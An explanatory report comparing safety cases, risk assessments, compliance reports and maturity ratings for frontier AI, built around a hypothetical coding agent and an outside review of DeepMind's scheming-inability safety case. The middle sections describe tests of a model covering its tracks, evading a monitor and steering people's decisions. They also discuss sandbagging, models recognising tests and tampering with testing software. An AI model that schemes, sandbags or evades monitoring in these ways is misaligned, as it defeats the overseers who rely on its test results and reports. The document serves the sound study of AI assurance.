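# Safety cases, risk assessments, compliance reports and maturity ratings for AI: what each can and cannot establish

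## Four documents and the question each one answers

Organisations write safety cases, risk assessments, compliance reports and maturity ratings, or pay others to write them, to show that they have a dangerous technology under control. All four come from older industries such as nuclear power, electrical goods and defence software. AI developers and governments now use them for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The four can look alike because any of them may contain test results, lists of safeguards and descriptions of company procedure. But each supports a different conclusion, so a reader who mistakes one for another will draw a conclusion that its author never argued for.

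| Document | Question | What its author judges | Usual author | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Is this system safe enough for this use in this setting? | A system in a setting | The developer or operator | Reviewers, then the board or regulator that decides |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely is it and how bad would it be? | A set of hazards | The organisation's engineers and risk staff | Managers who choose the safeguards |
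| Compliance report | Did the developer or the system meet the stated requirements? | Conduct or a product, against a set of rules | An auditor, a test laboratory or the developer's compliance staff | A regulator or a customer |
| Maturity rating | How developed are the organisation's safety practices? | An organisation | An outside assessor, or the organisation itself | Customers, investors and the organisation's own management |

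A hypothetical developer wants to use a coding agent inside its own network. A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, runs commands and edits code with little supervision. This one has write access to the company's code, and the company expects to give it a million tasks a year, or about 2,700 a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance on each task would happen on average once a year. Someone has to decide whether to deploy the agent, and that person might receive any of the four documents.

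### The safety case

A safety case is an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its definition on the Ministry of Defence's procurement standard, Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and to cover one particular use in one particular environment. In AISI's version, the environment is a particular training run or deployment.

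Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take the definition apart into four components:

- The objectives are the conditions that the system must meet to count as safe enough.
- The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if they are all true, together imply that the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence is whatever supports those claims (test results, expert opinion, reports from people who tried to break the safeguards), along with an account of how people produced it.
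- The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including the version of the system, its safeguards, who has access to it and for how long.

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the components with a sketch for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm even if it tried, and it breaks down into several "red lines", levels of dangerous capability that the model must not reach. Evaluation reports and outside testing supply the evidence. The scope includes an expiry condition. The developer allows a margin for expected improvements from better prompting and further training, and must write a new case once those improvements exceed the margin. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such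 a case would be sound.

A safety case's author bears the burden of proof, because the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The top-level claim, which the whole document sets out to justify, must be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues treat this as equivalent to saying that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Claims such as "the design follows the safety standards" and "we tested it with the best available techniques" can appear elsewhere in the safety case, but neither can be the top-level claim. Before the author can argue that the system is safe enough, someone must choose an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk or the condition at which a decision-maker will let a system go ahead.

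Suppose the coding agent's developer will accept a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 a year that the agent causes a serious security breach. Spread evenly over a million tasks, that comes to one in a billion per task. The safety case would then conclude:

> This version of the agent, with these permissions and this monitoring, is safe enough to work in our network for the next twelve months, because the chance that it causes a serious security breach in that time is below 1 in 1,000.

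The developer writes the safety case, a practice that comes from British regulation of hazardous plants. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002) explains that the operator of a plant writes the case because those who create a risk must manage it, and because only the operator knows the installation well enough to do the analysis. An independent regulator then challenges the case and can prohibit the activity if the shortcomings are serious. Wilkinson notes that once the regulator has accepted a case, an operator who runs the facility differently commits an offence.

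ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, identifies the operator as the "owner and prime user" of a safety case. According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, thought a safety case should first assure operators that their own approach to safety was systematic and thorough. He considered satisfying the regulator a secondary function. For AI, Buhl and colleagues envisage one team inside the company writing the case, another reviewing it and senior management making the decision, with outside auditors or a regulator involved where the stakes or the law require it.

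Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. A 1957 fire in a plutonium-production pile at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, every nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

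### The risk assessment

A risk assessment is the identification of possible harms, the estimation of their likelihood and severity, and their comparison with a criterion. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put its core into mathematical form. To ask "what is the risk?", on their account, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A full answer is a set of triplets:

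R = {⟨sᵢ, lᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, lᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequences. In one triplet for the coding agent, the scenario might be that the agent deletes a shared code repository, with a likelihood of 1 in 200 a year and a consequence of two days of lost work.

Standards Australia's *AS ISO 31000:2018* (2018), the Australian edition of the international risk management standard, divides risk assessment into three stages. Identification means finding and describing the risks. Analysis means working out their likelihood and consequences, and how well existing safeguards work. Evaluation means comparing the results with criteria the organisation set at the beginning. It should lead to a decision, which might be to do nothing further, keep the existing safeguards, analyse the risk more closely, consider new safeguards or reconsider the organisation's objectives.

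Much of what matters in a safety case falls outside those three stages. Choosing safeguards and deciding whether the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are applied) is acceptable both belong to a separate step, which the standard calls risk treatment. The standard also defines risk more broadly than harm to people, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, so a company can follow the standard faithfully while assessing threats to its revenue. Buhl and colleagues explicitly exclude a developer's legal, financial and reputational losses from the risks they consider. A reader of an AI company's risk assessment therefore needs to check whose losses it covers.

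The assessment of the coding agent might conclude:

> We found twelve ways the agent could cause a serious security breach. With current safeguards, the most likely, a hidden vulnerability in production code, has an estimated chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, and each of the twelve is within our limit for a single hazard.

This is useful, but it does not establish the safety case's conclusion. If all twelve hazards were as likely as the most likely one, the chances would add up to about 1 in 400 a year, well above the developer's overall limit of 1 in 1,000. To get below that limit, the safety case would have to show that the other eleven hazards together add less than 1 in 1,250, and give some reason to think that nobody had missed a thirteenth. A careful assessor might do part of this anyway, since under ISO 31000 organisations setting their risk criteria should consider how they will account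 for combinations of risks.

Engineers and insurers were estimating risks long before the Australian and New Zealand standards bodies published AS/NZS 4360 in 1995. Peace's *Risk management standard and deliver* describes it as the first published standard on risk management and the basis for ISO 31000, which followed in 2009. ISO (2018) presents the current edition as guidance that organisations can follow but cannot use for certification.

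### The compliance report

A compliance report shows that a developer or system meets the requirements of a stated law, standard or policy. Its author takes the requirements as given and checks the facts against them.

How much judgement a compliance report takes depends on the wording of the requirement, as Wilkinson's examples from British factory law show. The Power Press Regulations 1965 barred anyone from using a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can answer yes or no to whether this was done. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence securely "every dangerous part of machinery", without listing the parts or describing the fence. To report compliance with that Act, someone has to decide what is dangerous and what is secure, which is already part of arguing that the machine is safe.

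Specific rules shift responsibility for choosing adequate precautions to whoever wrote them. Sujan and colleagues write that under such rules, manufacturers and operators claim safety by meeting the regulator's standards and technical requirements, without having to show that they have met a higher-level goal. Buhl and colleagues say this helps outsiders, because specific rules are usually public and short enough to scrutinise, and compliance is easier to judge consistently. But they worry that regulators may not yet know which precautions to require for frontier AI.

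In AI the rules may be the developer's own. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its frontier models. Suppose the coding agent's developer has one, and that it requires staff to log every session, run a fixed set of tests before launch and have a person approve each change to production code. The compliance report would conclude:

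> The deployment meets all thirty requirements of our frontier safety framework that apply to agents working inside the company.

Buhl and colleagues argue that to turn this into a safety case, the developer would also have to justify the framework by explaining why a system that satisfies it poses no unacceptable risk.

The compliance report grew out of product certification. Starting in 1894, fire insurers in Chicago backed a laboratory, later known as Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical goods. Buyers and insurers could then rely on its findings without inspecting the wiring themselves.

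### The maturity rating

A maturity rating is a score or level that shows how developed an organisation's safety practices are. An assessor bases the rating on whether the organisation has written procedures, staff follow them, someone measures the results and management acts on the measurements.

Most such scales descend from the Capability Maturity Model for software. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing it in the late 1980s with funding from the US Department of Defense, which wanted a way to judge the firms that wrote its software. Its five levels run from improvised work that depends on individual effort to continuous improvement guided by measurement.

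People also speak of maturity without giving a score. Sujan and colleagues argue that safety management is still less mature in healthcare than in traditional safety-critical industries, and that this makes safety cases harder to introduce there. They worry that an organisation that does not routinely look for risks in advance may treat a safety case as one more form to fill in.

For the coding agent's developer, the rating might be:

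> The company's safety practices are at level 3 of 5, meaning they are written down and used in every team but not yet managed by measurement.

The agent does not appear in that sentence. The rating would be the same if the company had never built it.

### Where the documents overlap

In practice, the contents of these documents overlap, and a document's title doesn't reliably show what it contains. Wilkinson uses "safety case" to cover what some British laws call a "safety report". ONR uses the term for all the documentation an operator uses to demonstrate nuclear safety, and also for any part of it that the operator submits.

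ONR expects that documentation to include material that could also appear in the other three documents. The operator should identify significant faults and hazards, with their likelihoods and consequences, as in a risk assessment. It should demonstrate that it has met its legal duties, as in a compliance report. It should also consider safety culture, staffing and training, which a maturity assessor would want to see too. One of the legal duties is to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator cannot show that it has met this duty without arguing about the risk that remains, so a finding about compliance here comes close to a finding about safety.

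One document can sometimes do the job of another. Hospitals and factories that work with radiation manage the danger mainly through risk assessments under general radiation and workplace safety regulations. When similar work on a licensed nuclear site has no significant effect on nuclear safety, ONR considers that meeting those regulations is usually enough to satisfy the licence condition requiring an adequate safety case. This gives some support to the view that a good risk assessment is already a safety case, at least where the hazards are familiar and a regulator has decided in advance what is enough.

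The four documents differ in the conclusion their contents have to justify. Suppose outside testers spend two weeks trying to make the coding agent leak company secrets, and fail. In the compliance report, their work shows that the developer ran a test its framework requires, and it would show this even if the testers were bad at their job. The maturity assessor would be more interested in whether the company routinely commissions such tests and acts on the findings. The risk assessor can use the result to lower the estimated likelihood of a leak, by an amount that depends on the testers' skill. The safety case needs a further argument that two weeks of failed attempts are enough evidence about a year in which the agent will carry out a million tasks.

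## How a safety case supports its claim, and what outside reviewers found

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer does not share. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, a team of six outside reviewers, published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged that the case does not yet justify its conclusion in the strong form DeepMind's researchers gave it.

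Phuong and colleagues make what safety researchers call an inability argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with two arguments for systems that could cause harm: a control argument, that safeguards stop the harm, and a trustworthiness argument, that there is reason to trust the system not to cause it. (Stephen Barrett was lead editor of both papers.) With an inability argument, DeepMind doesn't have to prove anything about the model's aims, which would be harder.

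### DeepMind's argument, claim by claim

The top-level claim is that the model, in a particular deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind's researchers support it with two premises:

1. To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

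Stealth is the ability to act against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness consists of knowing facts about language models and the settings they run in, using those facts to get something done, and seeking out new information.

Write H for "the model could cause severe harm", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is then:

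H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

This is logically valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. A critic has to attack the premises.

The researchers support the claim that harm requires stealth by comparing the model to human employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They support the claim that harm requires situational awareness by citing what they describe as expert consensus.

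The premise that the model lacks one of the abilities is based on tests. DeepMind's researchers used five tests of stealth. In one, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, act on it, and alter or delete the traces before anyone finds them. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. In most of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model can finish a task on a Linux computer only if it realises that it must change a configuration file. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

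In that report, Google finds that the model has reached none of the "critical capability levels", the danger thresholds in Google's frontier safety framework, and concludes directly from this that the model is unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. The safety case gives some of the steps in between. For example, to conclude from the stealth scores that the model lacks stealth, Phuong and colleagues also need the claims that the tasks reflect the stealth real scheming would take and that the model does worse on them than humans do.

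Safety engineers often draw an argument like this as a tree, with the top-level claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations for doing so emerged in the 1990s, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) and goal structuring notation (GSN). Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, match up their terms, and the same piece of DeepMind's case fits either:

| CAE | GSN | Example from DeepMind's case |
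|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | The model lacks top human-level stealth |
| Argument | Strategy | The tasks reflect the stealth that scheming requires, so doing worse than humans on them shows a lack of it |
| Evidence | Solution | The model's scores and the human scores on five stealth tests |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of all UK military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN.

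The argument is the part of a safety case that people most easily leave out. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that DeepMind's diagram attaches test results directly to claims, without explaining why the results support them. Feakins and colleagues found the same fault in a template by AISI researchers, where evidence sits directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The omission matters because most of the doubt about DeepMind's case lies in the step from "the model failed our test" to "the model lacks the ability", and the diagram has no place for that step.

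### How doubt adds up

By the reviewers' breakdown, the stealth half of DeepMind's case needs five claims, all of which have to be true:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop employees from causing severe harm.
- DeepMind will oversee AI agents at least as closely as it oversees people.
- AI systems are similar enough to humans for the comparison to hold.
- The test tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would take.
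- The model does worse on those tasks than humans do.

Suppose someone is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the confidences multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If five claims are independent and we are 95% confident in each, we can be about 77% confident in a conclusion that needs all five. If the claims are not independent, that figure can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% when no two errors ever happen together, because the five doubts of 5% then add up to 25%, and 95% when a single mistake lies behind all five errors.

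Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both methods, multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts, to a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They also illustrate the effect of lower confidences with the claim that people could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They assume confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three supporting claims, which multiply to 43% before counting doubts about the connecting assumptions. They expect high confidence to be even harder to reach for a complete safety case.

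An argument can also be structured to reduce doubt. If severe harm would require both stealth and situational awareness, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. It therefore has two lines of argument for the same conclusion, which loses its support only if both fail. If each line has a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if the same flaw would invalidate both lines, the chance stays at 10%.

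DeepMind's researchers acknowledge a flaw of this sort. Both lines depend on the model having failed tests. It might have failed because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), because it recognised that it was being tested, or because the testers had not set it up to do its best. Any of these could affect both the stealth tests and the situational awareness tests, so the true figure is probably closer to 10% than to 1%.

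The reviewers would drop the either-or structure. They argue that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if someone put the relevant information in its prompt, and that a model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If the reviewers are right, DeepMind has to show that the model has neither ability. If each of those two claims has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 19% if the errors are independent, and 20% at worst.

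All these percentages measure confidence in the argument, which is easy to confuse with any probability stated in the claim itself. The safety case for the previous section's hypothetical coding agent claimed that its chance of causing a serious security breach was below 1 in 1,000 a year. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument for that figure, and thinks the chance of a breach might be 1 in 10 if the argument is wrong. The reviewer's overall estimate is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 1 in 170 a year. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so when the claimed risk is very small, the quality of the argument can matter far more than the claimed number.

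Methods for putting a number on confidence in a safety case, which could then be compared with a limit, have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases (the broader term for cases that may concern security or reliability as well as safety). Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or similar ways of combining evidence, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples given by the proposals' own inventors and showed that all twelve methods could produce implausible results.

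Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach is a much simpler special case. They first check that the argument is logically sound, and only then multiply the confidences or add the doubts. This avoids some of the problems, but someone still has to estimate the 95%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose getting such estimates from several language models acting as a panel of experts, which they say would make the estimates easier to reproduce. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and the group calls it an open question whether anyone can reach the level of confidence needed for catastrophic harms. The arithmetic is more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to deploy.

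### Searching for defeaters

The reviewers of DeepMind's case used Assurance 2.0, a method that relies more on searching for defeaters than on such numbers. Defeaters are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence is too weak to support the claim. For example, if the model may have been sandbagging, its low scores are weak evidence of what it can do. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a case in which an employee did cause severe harm under ordinary oversight.

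Under Assurance 2.0, each step of the argument should also be deductive where possible, meaning that the lower claims guarantee the higher one. This often requires adding a "side claim". For example, if a developer argues that a system is safe because the developer has dealt with three hazards, the step is deductive only with the side claim that there are no other hazards. The side claim also needs evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that without it, the safety case would have no place to record a doubt about a missing hazard.

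Evidence, on their account, has to do more than fit the claim. It must also be less likely if the claim is false. One measure of its weight, which they take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result runs from −1 to 1, with zero for worthless evidence. As an invented example, suppose a model without stealth would fail a stealth test 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure has a weight of about 0.81. If a stealthy model would usually hide its ability and fail 90% of the time, the weight is about 0.03. The weights differ only because of an assumption about how a dangerous model would behave, which the test can't settle.

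Assurance 2.0 allows a finished case to contain doubts, but the people who write it must search for them thoroughly. For each doubt, they must show that it doesn't hold, change the system or the argument, or knowingly accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They also suggest that a separate team write a counter-case, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion.

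### The review of DeepMind's case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues each gave about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. To avoid groupthink, all six first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before dividing up the structured work. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The closest comparable work they knew of was by METR, an evaluation organisation that had much more contact with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports.

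The reviewers could not tell what the top-level claim meant, because DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind describes it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers answer that until society settles on a threshold, the developer has to say which harms its safety case covers. They adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The claim is also broader than the argument for it, because it covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the evidence concerns harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

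The reviewers also could not tell exactly which system the claim was about. In practice, an AI agent is a language model surrounded by other software and people. The reviewers identified eleven components of such a system, including the software that assembles the model's prompts, its memory, its access to tools, the monitors, the logs, and the people who set tasks and approve results. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model itself. "Internal deployment" was just as vague. It might mean deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search.

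The paper describes three ways a scheming model could do damage: by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The reviewers considered this a useful start but not a hazard analysis. They found no structured record of hazards with causes and severities, no argument that the list was complete, no target for how far to reduce the risk and no estimate of the risk that remained. They acknowledged that the company may have such documents internally. The case was also meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions for when it would lapse, because it relies on the model lacking certain abilities and DeepMind is working to improve several of them, since an agent that understands its situation and plans well is a better product.

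The reviewers looked for counter-examples to the premise that harm requires top human-level stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

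The CrowdStrike outage is a strong counter-example to the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one than the reviewers suggest, because its loss was less than half of their own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. That reply doesn't help much, because if an honest mistake can get through review and crash millions of machines, a saboteur's change that looks like an honest mistake might too.

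The reviewers concluded that the literature DeepMind cites on situational awareness shows that it is a matter of degree and relevant to safety, but not that the "basic" level is the minimum needed for severe harm. One of the two sources cited for the "expert consensus" also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file problem, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it lacked persistence or used tools poorly. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative, those on covering tracks and evading a monitor. Another tested whether a model could steer people towards bad decisions, and current models succeeded without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers treated this as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, but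 added that the test measures persuasion more than stealth.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment, where it would have tools, memory and information that the tests left out. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for their own thinking, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

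The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. In each, they argue that DeepMind has not ruled out severe harm, not that such harm will happen.

In their counter-case on evaluations, the reviewers argue that black-box tests, which examine only a model's behaviour, are not enough to support a claim of this kind. They write that systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this through black-box testing alone. They also fault DeepMind for doing nothing to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. DeepMind could offer a partial defence that the reviewers do not discuss. Sandbagging requires enough situational awareness to recognise the test and work out why failing it would be useful, and a model that scored so poorly on the situational awareness tests is unlikely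 to manage that. But this argument is circular if those scores are the ones in doubt.

The first objection in the counter-case on human oversight is that DeepMind never specifies who reviews the model's work, how quickly reviewers can step in or who can shut the model down. The analogy with employees is also weak, because AI agents work faster than people and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of one model may share the same fault. Reviewers also get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right.

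The third counter-case is the most relevant to the other documents in this report. The reviewers argue that evidence about a product cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation behind it. They describe four ways a case built only on product tests can fail. The developer may update the model after testing it. The testing software may have faults, or an internally deployed model may have tampered with it. Commercial pressure may weaken the oversight that the case assumes. Staff may lack the competence, or work in too poor a safety culture, to notice these problems. An audit of how DeepMind controls changes to its models, or a rating of its safety practices, could help fill these gaps by supporting particular claims in the safety case.

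How badly the findings reflect on DeepMind depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for documents that support a deployment decision, but could not establish whether it had been used for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's later framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers praise the case as research for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses, and they say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

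The review is weaker evidence for its method than for its findings. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six reviewers, co-invented Assurance 2.0, and no second team tried a different method for comparison. The reviewers had already raised many of the main concerns in their first unstructured reading, although they had studied the method by then. They did show that a small team with little access can find serious gaps in a published case.

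### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She proposes having analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues largely accept the diagnosis. They note that a developer who wants to show that a model is bad at cyberattacks may end up testing it on tasks unlikely to bring out the ability. They propose using bias instead of trying to remove it. In court, the defence lawyer and the prosecutor each make the strongest case for their own side, and the court gets closer to the truth than if either had tried to be neutral. Similarly, the team that writes a safety case should face challengers from elsewhere in the company and then from outside it, and revise the case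 after each round. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

The court analogy has a weak point, because opposing biases cancel out only if the two sides have roughly equal access to the evidence and the person deciding listens to both. A court has a judge who belongs to neither side, and both lawyers can see the evidence, but the challengers in the DeepMind review worked one day a week from published documents, and nobody had to act on what they found.

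Bloomfield and Rushby see another problem with relying on outside reviewers, which is that they tend to arrive late and only occasionally. They therefore require a safety case's authors to record defeaters at every stage, and to assess whether the evidence supports the claim better than it supports the opposite claim.

The DeepMind case suggests that recording doubts is not enough. The reviewers list twenty defeaters, and DeepMind's researchers had already noted ten of them, including weaker oversight of AI agents than of people, noisy human baselines and the possibility of sandbagging. The researchers called these doubts important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate how much risk the doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Keeping a conclusion despite known problems is a form of bias, and listing defeaters does not correct it unless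 someone has the authority to reject the case.

### Whether safety cases work

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) favour safety cases, but in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* they acknowledge the criticism that robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach is lacking. The critics they cite include Leveson, and the team of Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who studied for NASA whether assurance cases work. Habli and colleagues add that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful.

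Their defence is that the main benefit comes from a way of working, in which people keep asking what could go wrong and explain openly why they think they have dealt with it. They accept that without this, a safety case can turn into paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the benefit hard to test and harder to require by law. If the benefit comes from the thinking behind the document, a company can give a regulator the document it demands and comply in full without gaining that benefit.

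Bloomfield and Rushby say assurance cases have served traditional safety-critical systems well but struggle with newer ones, such as autonomous systems that use machine learning. A good record in aviation or nuclear power is some evidence in favour of safety cases. But those industries also had licensing, detailed engineering standards and decades of operating data, so it is hard to separate the contribution of the safety case from the rest.

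### The critique from York

People who propose safety cases for AI appeal to that record. In a critique published in March 2026, Feakins and colleagues, three researchers at the University of York, point out that influential early papers on safety cases for frontier AI justify the idea by its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification no longer applies if AI researchers adopt the name without most of the methods.

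The York authors' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In the older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly write theirs about a finished model at the point of deployment. The York authors argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For an AI model, these decisions would include which dangerous material to remove from the training data, or whether to develop an architecture whose reasoning nobody can read.

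The York paper also calls for a proper hazard analysis and shows how unclear the current targets are. Its example is goal misspecification, a well-known hazard where developers train a model towards something other than what they meant. It is unclear whether this counts only once it might cause billions of dollars in damage, or only in a superintelligent model that is scheming. Someone has to decide before anyone can say the hazards are under control. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found the same problem with "severe harm". The agreement between the two groups makes their criticism somewhat more credible, although both come from the same safety-engineering tradition and would be inclined to look for the same omissions.

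The AI researchers can answer some of this criticism. The critique acknowledges that a few of them discuss the whole life of a system, if only briefly. Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for example, includes a condition for when the case expires. Engineers also choose an engine's parts and know a good deal about how each one fails, whereas developers train a frontier model and discover afterwards what it can do, so a safety case for a model will have to rely more on tests of the finished product. The York authors themselves doubt that many of their field's quantitative methods will carry over to AI. In their earlier paper, Habli and colleagues called the work on dangerous capabilities "significant and essential", while asking for it to become part of a wider case about the systems and settings in which people use the models.

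Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument in GSN whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the sketch sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is a better outline than one built on final tests alone. But the goal does not specify a model version, a setting or a threshold for "catastrophic", and the evidence comes from the published literature instead of from one system. The sketch would fail several of the checks that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied to DeepMind.

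The York proposal also leaves a problem with extreme harms. The authors note that if there is any chance a model could cause an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite, and so does the risk. They suggest that the ALARP principle, reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, eases this problem, because a developer may stop once the burden of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if the harm counts as infinite, no burden is disproportionate and the developer can never stop, so someone still has to put a finite limit on the risk.

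Feakins and colleagues at York defend safety cases against two other critics. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues, in a paper on safety evaluations, read British defence standards as letting a developer stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues call this close to a straw man, since the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until equipment leaves service. Both replies describe safety cases as the older industries intend them. Greenblatt's criticism may still apply to the safety cases that AI companies write, and Feakins and colleagues partly concede this when they say that he echoes their own criticism.

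## What a risk assessment establishes

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found no structured record of hazards behind it. Engineers produce such a record through a risk assessment. But an assessor can follow all the standard steps without arguing that the list of harms is complete, the estimates are sound or the limits are right.

### From a list of hazards to a decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford, examines how well each step of ISO 31000 and related standards works for frontier AI. Before listing any hazards, the organisation sets the scope of the assessment and the risk criterion. For the hypothetical coding agent, the scope is one version of the agent inside the company's network, and the criterion is still the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for a serious security breach.

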